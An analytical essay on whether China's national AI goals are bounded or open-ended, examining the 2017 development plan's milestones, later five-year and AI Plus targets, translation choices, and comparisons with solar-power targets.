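# Are China's state goals for AI bounded or open-ended? National plans, official statements on AGI, and American talk of dominance

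## How to tell a bounded state goal from an open-ended one

China's best-known statement of its goals for artificial intelligence (AI) is the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which the State Council, the country's cabinet, released in July 2017. The plan sets goals for 2020, 2025 and 2030. By 2030, Chinese AI "should achieve world-leading levels", in the translation by Creemers, Webster and colleagues (*Full Translation*, 2017). Chinese authorities have since added plans and targets, while American officials speak of winning a race and of dominance. Whether China's goals have an end point, a result after which the state would consider the job done, matters a good deal for predicting how the competition will go.

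The wording of China's 2030 goal does not show whether the goal is bounded or open-ended. The goal has a deadline, but whether China leads in 2030 depends partly on what laboratories in other countries have done by then. A government can also set such a goal without deciding what it will want after 2030.

### Bounded, open-ended and relative goals

A bounded goal sets a level that is enough, so it can be fully met. Connecting every village to the electricity grid is an example. An open-ended goal, such as increasing exports, can never be completed because more always counts as better.

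Researchers in AI safety make much the same distinction for machines. Arbital's *Task (AI goal)*, an entry in an online encyclopedia, defines a "task" as a goal that an AI can satisfy as fully as possible with limited effort, in a limited region and time. "Make as many paperclips as possible" is not a task, because more effort always produces a better result. In a less clear example from the entry, Disney's story of the sorcerer's apprentice, Mickey Mouse orders a broomstick to fill a cauldron, and the broomstick keeps pouring until the workshop floods. A full cauldron is an end point only if whoever is pouring stops when it is full.

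What a country must achieve to meet a relative goal, such as being first, depends on how others perform. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) describes and argues against a view of AI policy in which the decisive objective is to outrun a rival, usually China or the United States, and then lock in the lead. Such a goal is hard to keep meeting because a country can lose most of its lead even while its own technology improves. Abiri reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine to two per cent in thirteen months.

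A relative goal can be bounded, though people often treat such goals as open-ended. A country can fully achieve the goal of being first on a particular day, but it can never complete the goal of staying first, let alone that of getting as far ahead as possible.

Governments also set many minimum targets, which require a certain amount without implying that effort ends there. One example is the 2017 plan's figure for the core AI industry in 2030 ("exceeding 1 trillion RMB"). A clearer one is in the 15th Five-Year Plan, the national development plan for 2026–2030. EUCLERA's English translation, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, gives a target of more than 7 per cent annual growth in research and development spending. The same table gives 9.1 per cent for 2025. Since the minimum is below the pace China had already reached, it is probably not the amount the government thinks sufficient.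 The drafters could have chosen another kind of target, as they did for urban unemployment, which has a ceiling of 5.5 per cent, and for grain production capacity, which should be "around" 725 million tonnes.

The last term, satisficing, is Herbert Simon's word for behaviour that seeks a good enough option instead of the best one. In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978), Simon described a decision-maker who forms an aspiration for how good an option he should find, searches, and stops at the first option that meets it. He was explaining how people in firms choose when they cannot work out the best choice, so applying the idea to a national strategy stretches it somewhat.

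Two of Simon's other remarks apply well to states, however. He observed that aspirations rise where good options are plentiful and fall where conditions are harsh. He also allowed that in the long run a chooser whose aspirations keep adjusting might choose just as an optimiser would, once the time and resources spent searching are counted. A state could thus settle for "good enough" in every plan, raise that standard after each success, and over thirty years be hard to tell apart from a state that had always wanted as much as it could get. A single target is therefore weak evidence of whether a state's goal is bounded or open-ended, and a series of targets is stronger evidence.

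### The five questions

The following test applies to any state goal, whichever government wrote it.

1. **Is there a level that is enough?** This question does most of the work. "At least" before a number usually means that the authors have left it unanswered.
2. **Is there a date?** A date limits time, not ambition. "As much as possible by 2030" has a deadline and no level, whereas "electricity in every village" has a level and no deadline.
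3. **Is the standard fixed or relative?** One sentence can contain both. The 15th Five-Year Plan looks ahead to 2035, by when China is to double its GDP per head from the 2020 figure, which is fixed, and reach the level of "moderately developed countries", which moves as those countries grow.
4. **Is there a stated sequel?** The authors may say that the work then stops, or passes into maintenance, or continues towards something larger. Often they say nothing.
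5. **Does anything rank above the goal?** A higher priority can cap the goal, as a budget or a safety rule does. It can also be the thing the goal is for, and then the goal tends to inherit its shape: a bounded target that serves an open-ended purpose is likely to get a successor.

The fourth question needs some care in China's case, because every five-year plan routinely has a successor. Article 31 of the law on national development planning, adopted in March 2026, requires the State Council to evaluate each plan before its period ends and submit the evaluation to the legislature with the draft of the next plan (text in Wei 2026, *Law on National Development Plans*). So a new target that follows an old one is little evidence that a goal is open-ended. It matters more whether the new target is for more of the same, for something different, or just for upkeep.

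A goal can be bounded on some of these questions and open-ended on others. The answers can't sensibly be added up into a score, and the cases people argue about are the mixed ones.

### A port with three possible goals

Suppose a government gives its port one of three goals: to handle 10 million containers a year by 2030, to be the busiest port in the region by 2030, or to stay the busiest by the widest possible margin.

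| | 10 million by 2030 | Busiest by 2030 | Stay busiest by the widest margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enough? | Yes, 10 million | Yes, first place, but nobody can put a number on it in advance | No |
| Date? | 2030 | 2030 | None |
| Fixed or relative? | Fixed | Relative | Relative |
| Sequel? | None stated | None stated; holding first place in 2031 may or may not count | The order never lapses |
| Anything above it? | None stated | None stated | None stated |

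The first order is only just bounded. If the government adds "at least" before "10 million", the figure becomes a minimum, and a port authority that reaches it in 2028 has no instruction about whether to keep building. Even without those two words, a nervous director might build capacity for 14 million to be sure of reaching 10 million, which is roughly the broomstick's mistake.

Success under the second order depends partly on the rival port. The port could handle 30 million containers and still fail because the port across the bay handled 31 million. It could also succeed by doing nothing if an earthquake closed its rival. On 1 January 2031, the director couldn't tell from the order alone whether it still applied and would have to ask.

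No number of containers is enough to satisfy the third order, because a lead of two million is better than a lead of one million, and a lead of three million is better still.

The bottom row of the table is the easiest to overlook. If the government adds "without dredging the wetland", even the third order has a limit, but the limit comes from the wetland and the order itself is as open-ended as before. A port that exists to supply one steelworks only has to handle what the steelworks needs, but if the port exists to make the region as rich as possible, a figure of 10 million is probably a stage on the way to a larger one.

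The difference also matters to neighbouring ports. Any number of ports can handle 10 million containers, but only one can be the busiest. The first order gives the port authority no reason to care how the port across the bay performs. The second gives it a reason to hope that its rival does badly, at least until 2030, and the third makes that reason permanent. This is why foreign governments care how a state's goals are structured as well as how large they are.

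Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks, and superintelligence is AI far more capable than people. AGI is the more bounded goal because it gives a government a threshold to aim for, though experts dispute where it lies, while superintelligence has no obvious upper limit.

### Which Chinese texts carry weight

Chinese official texts on AI differ a lot in authority, so a phrase from a newspaper editorial should count for less than a line in a national plan. The ranking here is a working rule that starts from the Communist Party's position above the state. The Washington think-tank CSIS considers the report to the Party Congress, which meets every five years, arguably the most authoritative document in the system. The report has to cover every field of policy, so it gives little room to any one technology.

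Readouts, the official summaries of Politburo meetings, rank close behind. The Politburo, the Party's body of about two dozen senior leaders, also holds study sessions where an outside expert leads a discussion on a chosen subject. CSIS treats the choice of subject as an important signal of the leadership's priorities. Officials learn from a readout that AI matters and roughly in which direction to push, but seldom how much would be enough.

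Five-year plans are the most useful texts for the five questions because they have high authority and contain actual figures. On 12 March 2026 the National People's Congress, China's legislature, approved the 15th Five-Year Plan and passed the planning law. Xinhua's *China adopts law on national development planning* (2026) presents the law as formalising a system that had long existed. The text in Wei's comparison shows where the plans' authority comes from. The State Council draws up the plan from proposals by the Party's Central Committee. Other plans must conform to it, central government money goes first to its major tasks, and superiors use its results as an important reference when judging the performance of regions and departments. Changing a plan halfway requires the agreement of the Party leadership and then a vote of the legislature's standing committee. *National Development Planning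 Law*, a summary by the consultancy China Policy, reports that the legislator Zhou Guangquan described one purpose of the law as keeping long-term priorities from shifting with economic cycles or changes of personnel.

Drafters mark each numerical target in a five-year plan as "binding" or "anticipatory". Roughly, the government is responsible for meeting a binding target and expects an anticipatory one to be met largely through the efforts of firms. EUCLERA's translation of the 15th plan shows that the targets for forest cover and air quality are binding. The three innovation targets, which cover research spending, patents and the digital economy's share of GDP, are all anticipatory.

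State Council plans for particular fields, such as the 2017 plan, rank below the five-year plan. The cabinet's AI Plus document of August 2025, on spreading AI through the economy, public services and government, has similar standing to the 2017 plan. Both go into far more detail about AI than a five-year plan can. But where the 2017 plan and the 15th Five-Year Plan differ, the latter is the better guide to present policy because it is more recent and ranks higher.

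Ministries then write action plans, which usually cover a few years and often a single industry. These plans are good evidence of what officials will work on next year, but rather poor evidence of the leadership's ultimate goals.

Leaders' speeches are hard to rank because their weight depends on the speaker and the audience. An instruction from Xi Jinping, the Party's general secretary, can outweigh a cabinet plan, while a vice-minister's speech at the opening of a trade fair may commit nobody to anything. A speech to foreign diplomats also serves a different purpose from one to Party officials. State-media commentary ranks last because editors at a Party newspaper can show how the leadership wants the public to understand a policy, but they do not set the goal.

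### Wording and aim

A goal's framing is its wording, and its aim is what the people who set it want. The two can differ in either direction. A port director who privately wants to outdo the port across the bay may ask for money to handle 10 million containers, because lenders like a specific number. Another may promise "the busiest port in the world" to raise staff morale but be satisfied with a decent profit. A reader applying the five questions would classify both statements correctly but misjudge what each director wants.

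In China the gap comes from how the state is organised. Sun, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Creation of the Chinese Adaptive Policy Communication Corpus*, describe a system that is politically centralised but administratively decentralised. Leaders in Beijing issue directives, and local officials have to work out how to act on them. The centre therefore chooses its wording partly to manage those officials, keeping it loose where it wants experiments and strict where it wants obedience. Drafters may have written a phrase about leading the world for a provincial mayor, not for foreign analysts.

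Careful readers can still largely agree on what sort of instruction a text contains. When annotators sorted directives by type for the same study, their agreement reached 0.86 on Fleiss's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. This agreement is evidence only about framing, so evidence about aims has to come from elsewhere, such as budgets and what officials did after meeting a target.

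How a goal is framed can also change what a state does, whatever its leaders intended. Simon developed his theory partly from a puzzle in Milwaukee in the 1930s, where two public agencies ran the city's playgrounds together. Their heads seemed to agree on the programme's purpose but quarrelled constantly over money, because one saw green spaces that needed upkeep and the other saw children who needed supervision. Simon concluded that when people cannot connect a large goal to particular actions, they judge their decisions by smaller goals that they can connect. A provincial official who has no way to measure "world-leading" can easily measure the local AI industry against a figure in yuan, and will probably work to that figure.

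## The milestones for 2020, 2025 and 2030 in China's 2017 AI plan

### How the plan came about

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind laboratory, beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go, at least ten years before experts had expected a machine to. The analyst Elsa Kania, in The Diplomat's *China's AI Agenda Advances*, thinks the match helped prompt China's decision to write a national AI plan. She also points to the AI strategies the Obama administration published in 2016, though some came out only after Beijing had approved the plan's drafting in July.

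At a briefing that China's State Council Information Office (2017) held the day after the plan's release, the vice-minister of science and technology, Li Meng, traced the plan to July 2016, when Xu Kuangdi and other members of China's national academies proposed a major AI research programme. By his account, the leadership quickly agreed and also ordered a plan. The science ministry, the economic planning commission and the Chinese Academy of Engineering drafted it under Vice-Premier Liu Yandong, and several hundred experts took part.

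AI was a fairly late addition to China's science priorities. A three-year plan from May 2016, translated by CSET as *"Internet+" Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan*, dealt with applications such as smart homes, self-driving cars and wearables. That August the government listed fifteen scientific "megaprojects" to run to 2030, but AI was not among them until the science ministry added it as the sixteenth in May 2017. In *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI*, Creemers, Triolo and colleagues (2017) suspect that institutional self-interest played some part, because the ministry was losing influence and the 2017 plan ties AI to virtually every other science programme of note.

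*新一代人工智能发展规划* (2017), by China's State Council, says that China already ranked second in the world for scientific papers and patents in AI, and led it in speech and image recognition. But it acknowledges that China lacked major original results and was far behind in basic theory, core algorithms, high-end chips, components and software. It adds that Chinese institutes and firms had not built an ecosystem with international influence, and that the country had far too few top researchers.

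### The three steps

| | By 2020 | By 2025 | By 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General level | Technology and applications overall in step with the world's advanced level | Major breakthroughs in basic theory; some technologies and applications world-leading | Theory, technology and applications world-leading overall |
| Core AI industry | More than 150 billion yuan | More than 400 billion yuan | More than 1 trillion yuan |
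| Related industries | More than 1 trillion yuan | More than 5 trillion yuan | More than 10 trillion yuan |
| Laws and ethics | First ethical norms, policies and regulations, in some areas | First system of laws, ethical norms and policies; ability to assess and control AI safety | A more complete system of laws, ethical norms and policies |

The wording in the top row changes from "advanced" (先进) in 2020 to "leading" (领先) in 2025 and 2030. An advanced level is usually one that several countries have reached, while a leading one is at or near the front. English translations don't always distinguish the two. In its translation of the State Council's *A New Generation of Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017), the Foundation for Law and International Affairs has Chinese industry reaching "the international advanced level" in 2030, where the Chinese text has "leading".

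Four of the five questions give different answers for different kinds of milestone:

| | Yuan figures | "In step" | "World-leading" | Laws and ethics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enough? | Not stated: every figure is a minimum | Parity | Being in the lead, with no stated measure | A first system by 2025; in 2030 only "more complete" |
| Date? | 2020, 2025, 2030 | 2020 | 2025 for some technologies, 2030 overall | 2020, 2025, 2030 |
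| Fixed or relative? | Fixed | Relative | Relative | Fixed |
| Sequel? | A bigger figure until 2030, then none | Leading | From "some" to "overall", then none | A fuller system until 2030, then none |

The milestones for 2020, 2025 and 2030 are all subordinate to the same larger national aims.

### What the yuan figures measure

The money targets look like the firmest part of the plan because they are fixed, measurable amounts that don't change when foreign laboratories advance. The 2030 target for the core industry is 1 trillion yuan, which was worth about $148 billion when the plan came out.

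The milestones are less firm than they first appear. The core-industry figures imply growth of about 22 per cent a year from 2020 to 2025 and 20 per cent a year after that, which is fast but believable. The growth implied before 2020 is harder to explain. The plan gives no figure for 2017, so Caixin Global's *China Outlines Ambitions to Become World Leader in AI by 2025* (2017) used an estimate of 15.2 billion yuan from the firm iiMedia Research. On that basis, the industry had to grow tenfold in three years, more than doubling every year, and then slow abruptly. Either the drafters expected an extraordinary start or they counted a lot of business that iiMedia left out.

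Nobody can tell which from the text, because it doesn't define the "core industry". In December 2017, *促进新一代人工智能产业发展三年行动计划* (2017), by China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, was still calling for a system of AI industry statistics. The State Council had therefore published its targets before the government had settled how to measure progress towards them, and whether the industry reached them depends partly on whose figures are used.

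The figures for related industries are even rougher. They are nearly seven times the core industry figure in 2020, more than twelve times in 2025 and ten times in 2030. The drafters probably picked round numbers, since it is hard to think of an economic model that would produce this pattern.

A plan with both a fixed target and a relative goal can truthfully be called a success or a failure, depending on which measure is used, as an earlier Chinese plan shows. Mcdonald (2017), in *China announces goal of AI leadership by 2030*, recalls that in 2009 Beijing planned to become a leader in electric cars, with sales of 5 million a year by 2020. In 2016 China overtook the United States as the biggest market, with sales of just over 300,000, about 6 per cent of the 2020 target.

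### Parity, leadership and the law

"In step" in the 2020 milestone means parity, and most readers at the time understood it that way. *China aims to build leading AI industry by 2030* (Wang, 2017), an article for the state broadcaster CGTN, interpreted the milestone as reaching the same level as leading countries such as the United States. Parity is a relative goal because the level to match keeps rising, but a country meets it by catching up, and its rivals lose nothing when it does.

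The Chinese government treated parity as a step towards leading, though. China's Ministry of Science and Technology describes a two-step strategy for its main AI programme in its 2020 guide for grant applicants, *科技创新2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目2020年度项目申报指南*, in which China would first run alongside the others (并跑) and then run in front (领跑).

"World-leading" is the hardest of the milestones to check. In their commentary on the plan, Creemers and colleagues contrast it with the American moon landing, which had the simple, clear objective of sending someone to the Moon and bringing them back. The 2017 plan is closer to a long wish list, and AI is not a single race. A Chinese firm might develop language technology that serves Chinese speakers better than any other system serves its users, yet be unable to sell the same service in other languages. The plan has no rule for deciding whether that would count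 as world-leading.

Under the 2025 milestone, "some" technologies and applications were to reach a world-leading level. But the drafters had written a few pages earlier that China already led the world in speech and image recognition. Read literally, the technology half of the milestone had already been met when the State Council released the plan. The drafters presumably wanted more technologies to reach that level, but they didn't say how many or which ones.

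For 2030, the plan replaces "some" with "overall" (总体). Creemers and colleagues omit the word from their full translation, so that China's "theories, technologies, and applications" are to reach world-leading levels, whereas the legal database China Justice Observer's *The Development Plan for the New-Generation Artificial Intelligence (2017)* translates it as "generally". The word makes the goal broader than the 2025 one, but also looser. China could be behind in chips, for example, and still claim to lead overall if it were far enough ahead in applications. Whoever makes the claim decides how to weigh one against the other.

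The legal and ethical milestones are the only ones the government can meet on its own, without help from the market and whatever other countries do. They are also the easiest to meet. "Initially establishing" some norms in some areas by 2020 could mean almost anything, and a legal system can always become "more complete". The last legal milestone therefore has no endpoint on paper, though it would be unreasonable to call it a boundless ambition.

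### "The" or "a" centre of AI innovation

The phrase foreign readers remember best comes from the 2030 milestone, which is for China to become 世界主要人工智能创新中心, literally "world main [or major] (*zhuyao*) artificial intelligence innovation centre". Chinese has no articles and does not normally mark nouns as singular or plural, so the phrase can mean the world's main centre, a main centre, or one of the main centres, and an English translator has to choose one.

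The full translation by Creemers and colleagues uses "the world's primary AI innovation center". *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (Triolo and Goodrich, 2018) and the OECD's policy database entry, *National New Generation AI Plan*, use the same phrase. Kania writes "premier", which is slightly stronger because it means the best as well as the biggest. The Foundation for Law and International Affairs has "the major" centre of the world, an awkward compromise because "the" implies a single centre while "major" implies several.

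Other English versions used "a". The State Council's own English summary, *China issues guideline on artificial intelligence development* (2017), has "a global innovation center in this field", without "major". Xinhua's *AI development plan shows China's vision* (2017) and Caixin Global both have "a major center", and Mcdonald's report for the Associated Press has "a principal world center". The trade-monitoring service Global Trade Alert (2017) went furthest, summarising the goal as becoming the "unquestioned world leader", which has no basis in the Chinese text.

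The split between "a" and "the" doesn't follow nationality. The Associated Press, an American agency, chose "a", while China's state-owned CGTN chose "the world's premier AI innovation center". The split therefore doesn't show that Chinese officials toned the phrase down for foreigners, even though Li Meng was telling reporters that the plan did not challenge any country's standing.

The choice matters because there can be only one primary centre, so China would meet that goal only if the United States stopped being first. Becoming a major centre means passing a threshold, which China, the United States and Europe could all do by 2030. That goal would also be much easier, because China already ranked second for papers and patents in 2017 and could have claimed to be a major centre then.

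Other uses of *zhuyao* in the plan give some evidence of its meaning. In the opening pages, the State Council puts the same pair of words, "world" and *zhuyao*, before "developed countries". Both full translations give "the world's major developed countries", which clearly refers to a group. But *zhuyao* also appears in the 2025 step, where AI is to become the "main driving force" of industrial upgrading, and there it more naturally suggests a single force.

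Nearby wording suggests that China would be one of a group of leaders. The 2020 milestone calls for several "globally leading" firms, so the plan allows for more than one leader at a time. The 2030 milestone ends by looking ahead to China joining the front ranks of innovative countries, which also implies a group. But the drafters also wanted a first-mover advantage and the "commanding heights" of AI technology, which are difficult to share.

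"One of the world's main centres" probably fits a little better than "the world's primary centre", but neither is a mistranslation. An argument that rests on the word "primary" or "a" depends on a choice the translator had to make. The choice between "a" and "the" also affects only half of the goal. The other half, reaching a world-leading level overall, is relative to other countries in every translation. Several countries could meet it together if "leading" means belonging to a top tier well ahead of the rest, but only one could if it means being ahead of everyone.

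### How the industry ministry turned the 2020 step into tasks

An official can't do much with an instruction to be in step with the world. The industry ministry's action plan for 2018–2020, issued five months after the national plan, supplied something more practical. Some of its targets for 2020:

| Area | Target |
|---|---|
| Face recognition in complex, moving scenes | Detect more than 97% of faces; identify more than 90% correctly |
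| Chinese speech recognition | 96% accuracy on average; more than 92% from five metres away |
| Translation between Chinese and English | More than 85% accuracy |
| Medical imaging for common diseases | Detect more than 95% of cases; under 1% false negatives; under 5% false positives |
| Chips for running AI in data centres | 128 trillion operations a second; more than 1 trillion per watt |
| Smart televisions | At least 90% of the market |
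| "Digital workshops" in factories | Running costs and product development time each down by 20% |

Speech recognition shows how the broad goal led to these numbers. The State Council wanted Chinese AI in step with the world's advanced level. The industry ministry narrowed this to particular products, including speech recognition, which should reach an "internationally advanced level". It then set a speech recognition accuracy target of 96 per cent.

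At the last stage, the relative goal becomes a set of fixed targets that no longer compare China with other countries, much as Simon's account of organisations would predict. If Chinese systems had recognised 96 per cent of speech in 2020 while foreign ones recognised 99 per cent, the ministry would have met its target, but the country would have missed the goal behind it. If every system in the world had stalled at 94 per cent, the ministry would have missed its target, but the country would have met its goal.

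Most of these are still minimum targets, and some are less exact than they look. An accuracy figure means little without an agreed test, and the same action plan calls for standard test data and an independent testing platform, which suggests that China did not yet have adequate ones. The 95 per cent figure in the medical target is redundant because, as doctors usually define the terms, a system with under 1 per cent false negatives already catches more than 99 per cent of cases. Where the ministry had no number, it used vaguer terms, saying for example that translation between Chinese and minority languages should "significantly" improve.

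DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) of the action plan mistakenly says that smart factories will lower their "energy utilization rate" by 10 per cent. The Chinese text says they will raise it, meaning that they will get more out of the energy they use.

The science ministry also tied research money to specific tasks. Its 2020 guide offered 560 million yuan for 22 tasks, each running for three to five years. Applicants had to find matching funds of at least two yuan for each yuan from the state for common technologies and applications, and at least one for sensing and chips. The state's contribution was well under one per cent of the 2020 industry target and could hardly produce the industry by itself. The plan depended on firms and local governments for most of the money.

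Local governments had far less precise instructions. The think-tank MacroPolo argues that the State Council could not have written a detailed roadmap for a technology with so many uses. It sees the 2030 goal as a signal to mayors, university presidents and provincial transport chiefs that promoting AI would bring rewards. They responded by buying AI products and subsidising AI companies. By Kania's count, as many as 19 cities and provinces may have been working on AI policies by early 2018. Beijing was then planning a 13.8-billion-yuan park for up to 400 AI firms.

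In practice, the same national plan produced bounded tasks in one place and something close to an open-ended competition in another. An engineer with a target of 96 per cent can tell when she has reached it, but a mayor who knows only that Beijing rewards AI has no figure at which to stop and every reason to build a bigger park than the next city. The ministry's numerical targets also ended in 2020, so they do not define "world-leading overall".

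### After 2030

The 2017 plan sets no milestone after 2030. It does not specify whether work should then stop, shift to maintenance, or continue towards a larger goal with its own deadline.

Under the plan, reaching the 2030 goal should lay "an important foundation" for China to join the front ranks of innovative countries and become an economic power. AI is also supposed to start a new cycle of growth lasting more than a decade, perhaps several decades. Research should go through "rolling development and continuous improvement" (滚动发展和持续提升). The guiding principles tie the effort to national rejuvenation and to the "two centenary goals", the second of which is set for 2049, a hundred years after the founding of the People's Republic.

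These aims rank above every milestone in the plan, and the plan sets no level of AI that would be enough to meet them, so it was likely from the start that another goal would follow the one for 2030. One passage requires officials to keep AI within safe and controllable limits, which could act as a cap, but it sets no point at which development would have to stop.

The chapter on carrying out the plan includes a slogan about following one blueprint "through to the end" (一张蓝图干到底). The slogan is about persistence, so the word "end" shouldn't be given much weight. Under the same chapter, officials must evaluate the plan yearly and at mid-term, and adjust it as the technology changes, much as Simon's chooser adjusts his aspirations.

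Creemers's account of Chinese policymaking in the translators' commentary may explain why the plan has no fourth step. He compares the process to a pyramid of champagne glasses. At the top is the main tension of the period, which in 2017 was between the nation's needs and its lagging productivity. Smaller problems flow down from it, and the country has to solve them all before it can move on to the next stage. On this view, 2030 ends one stage, and planners would normally define the next one when they reached it.

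The state could also have let the goal fade without meeting or replacing it, and nothing in the 2017 text rules this out. Triolo and Goodrich point out that earlier government-wide pushes, for the "internet of things" in 2008 and big data in 2013, seemed to have faded, and in early 2018 they wondered whether the AI plan would go the same way. But in August 2025, before the plan's 2030 end date, the State Council issued a follow-up, the AI Plus document, with steps for 2027, 2030 and 2035 (China Electronics News, 2025).

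## The targets China set after 2017

A state with a bounded goal should stop or ease off once it meets that goal. China's core AI industry is a test case, because officials report that it passed the 2017 plan's target for 2030 about five years early.

### The core industry passes 1 trillion yuan

Officials at a national conference on industrial policy announced in December 2025 that the core AI industry had passed 1 trillion yuan, according to 人民網's *中国AIコア産業の規模が1兆元を突破* (2025), from the Japanese edition of People's Daily Online. A month later, the industry ministry expected the total for 2025 to exceed 1.2 trillion yuan, according to Xinhua's *China home to over 6,000 AI firms in 2025* (2026). In March, the minister, Li Lecheng, said that it had, according to Caixin's *China Accelerates AI Push as Industry Surpasses 1.2 Trillion Yuan* (2026).

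In December 2026, Xinhua's *China's core AI industry tops 1.2 trillion yuan* (2026) reported the figure again, citing Wei Wei, head of the ministry's science and technology department, who put the core industry above 1.2 trillion yuan and the number of AI companies above 6,600. Xinhua gives no year for the figure, and 王, 孙 and 杜 (2026), in *我国人工智能核心产业规模超1.2万亿元*, introduce it with "currently" (目前), but it is almost certainly from 2025. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the ministry, dates it to 2025 in China Daily's *AI industry surpasses 1.2t yuan in '25* (2026) and estimates that the industry grew by 40 per cent that year. If it grew by even 30 per cent in 2026, the total would be above 1.5 trillion yuan by year-end.

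By the ministry's count, the industry in 2025 was three times the size of the 2017 plan's target for that year. CAICT's growth rate implies that it had reached about 860 billion yuan in 2024, already more than double the 2025 target.

It is harder to say whether this is the industry the State Council had in mind in 2017, because its plan left "core industry" undefined. The definition was still in progress in August 2026, when China Daily reported that CAICT had led the drafting of two standards, one for defining the AI sector and one for identifying AI companies, so that statisticians and policymakers could work from the same basis.

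The result depends heavily on how the industry is defined. CAICT attributes 55 per cent of it to applications, 38 per cent to infrastructure and only 7 per cent to models and the software frameworks for building them. Without applications, the 2025 total is about 540 billion yuan, which is still above that year's milestone but little more than half of the 2030 figure. Models and frameworks alone come to about 84 billion yuan.

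The ministry continued to promote AI after the figure was passed. In January 2026 Zhang Yunming, a vice-minister, noted that the government had launched a national AI investment fund of 60 billion yuan. In December Wei promised further work on high-end chips and algorithms, and said the ministry would use the fund to attract private capital.

This is weaker evidence of an open-ended goal than it looks, because the 2030 milestone was not only to reach a trillion yuan but also to become world-leading overall. Officials who have reached the trillion yuan but not the overall lead still have a reason to carry on, whether or not they would stop after achieving both.

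### How solar power outran its targets

Solar power provides a longer record of what happens after China sets a minimum target. In December 2016 the National Energy Administration planned for 110 gigawatts of solar capacity "or more" by the end of 2020. China had about 130 gigawatts by the end of 2017 and about 250 by the end of 2020. In December 2020 Xi Jinping pledged more than 1,200 gigawatts of wind and solar power combined by 2030, and China passed that level in July 2024. In September 2025 he said China would aim for 3,600 gigawatts by 2035.

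The 110-gigawatt target was only a minimum, so solar capacity could grow past it even if Beijing wanted no more than it had asked for. Local governments wanted the investment, manufacturers wanted the sales, and panels kept getting cheaper.

The government did slow construction once, in May 2018, when it abruptly cut subsidies and stopped approving new subsidised solar farms. New installations fell from about 53 gigawatts in 2017 to 30 in 2019. The government acted because the subsidy bill was growing, not because China had passed its target.

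Overshooting a target is therefore poor evidence of what the leadership wanted. Planners who dislike missing targets have good reason to set low ones, especially when they announce them to foreign governments. The leadership's response to an overshoot is better evidence. With solar power, it set a new target three times as high.

The comparison between solar power and AI has limits. Solar capacity is measured in a standard unit, the gigawatt, while two Chinese institutes' estimates of the AI industry's size can differ by trillions of yuan. AI also has far more uses than solar power, so it is harder to say what "more of the same" would be.

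### What AI Plus counts

In the national targets of AI Plus, the State Council (2025) shifted its focus from how much AI companies earn to how widely people use AI. It set no new yuan figure for the industry and asked only that the core industries of the "intelligent economy" be growing rapidly by 2027. Its drafters probably knew that the industry was close to 1 trillion yuan.

The State Council's new targets are for adoption of "new generation" smart devices and intelligent agents (programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf) to exceed 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. By 2035 China should have "fully entered" a new stage of development, that of an intelligent economy and smart society, but the State Council gave no figure for this goal.

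The percentages in the text apply to devices and agents, though many summaries describe the goal as putting AI into 90 per cent of the economy. The State Council's examples of smart devices include connected cars, AI phones and computers, robots, home appliances and wearables. In Chinese, the State Council uses the same phrase, 应用普及率, for the 2027 and 2030 targets. CSET's English translation has "penetration rate" for 2027 and "adoption rate" for 2030, which might suggest two different measures. The State Council also adds 等 ("and so on") after "intelligent agents", so the list of things to count is open-ended.

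The State Council did not specify what the percentage is a share of. It could be a share of people, households, companies, devices in use or devices sold this year. Officials and state media have published several figures that could be read as progress towards the target. One set appears in *我国人工智能相关产业今年增速将超30%* (朱 and 张, 2026), which reports a briefing by the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning commission. Another appears in a China News Service commentary carried by AFPBB News as *人工知能産業の目標は10兆元* (2026).

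| What it measures | Level | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Larger manufacturers that use AI | Over 30%, December 2026 | Xinhua |
| People who use generative AI | 42.8%, 2025 | AFPBB News |
| AI models among phones and computers sold | Expected to pass half in 2026 | 朱 and 张 |
| AI penetration of "key industries" | Over 80%, July 2026 | 朱 and 张 |

China had passed the 2027 target a year and a half early by the last measure, but was less than halfway there by the first. The figure for manufacturers is perhaps the closest to an official measure, since 王 and colleagues use the same term for it, 应用普及率, that the State Council used for its targets. But it covers AI technology in general, not devices and agents, and leaves out everyone who doesn't work in a factory.

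Adoption could be measured better. 魏 (2026) reports that the national statistics bureau's team in Hefei surveyed 200 manufacturers of all sizes about their use of AI. A national survey of this kind, repeated every year with the same questions, would show whether adoption was rising, though not how much the companies that answer "yes" rely on AI.

Judged by the five questions, the percentage targets are closer to a bounded goal than any of the 2017 plan's economic milestones. They have dates and don't depend on how other countries perform. They are minimums, but a share can't exceed 100 per cent, so a government that reaches 90 has little room to raise the target.

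The 2027 step complicates this because it calls for China to integrate AI with six fields, from science to governance, and to do so 率先, which means "before others." This could mean before other countries, or in these six fields before the rest of the economy. CSET's translation, "take the lead," suggests the first reading, but the second seems at least as natural because the drafters had just listed the six fields as priorities.

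### Targets as signals

Rebecca Arcesati, an analyst at the Berlin think-tank MERICS, doubts that the percentages should be read as targets. In *China's next five-year bet on AI*, she calls them aspirational and describes them as signals to Party cadres and companies about where the central government expects them to put their efforts. The detailed instructions are in plans for particular industries and provinces.

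The manufacturing plan fits her description. CSET's *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative* translates a follow-up policy whose tasks include selecting 1,000 benchmark companies, which an official can count. The policy also calls for a "globally leading" open-source ecosystem, which is as hard to check as "world-leading" in the 2017 plan.

In December 2025 the government of Chongqing, a south-western municipality of about 32 million people, published an action plan that promised to pass 70 per cent by 2026, a year ahead of the national schedule, and 80 per cent by 2027. This is easier to explain if the number is a way of showing enthusiasm to Beijing than if it is a measured requirement.

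In July 2026 the city published a longer plan, 重庆市人民政府's *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026). Its table of 13 indicators has columns for 2025 levels and 2030 targets. For the adoption of AI devices and agents, the target is 90 per cent, but the table has a dash in place of the 2025 level. So Chongqing had promised 70 per cent for 2026 without publishing a starting point. The city still has to build a statistical system for the intelligent economy, and will do so "according to national arrangements".

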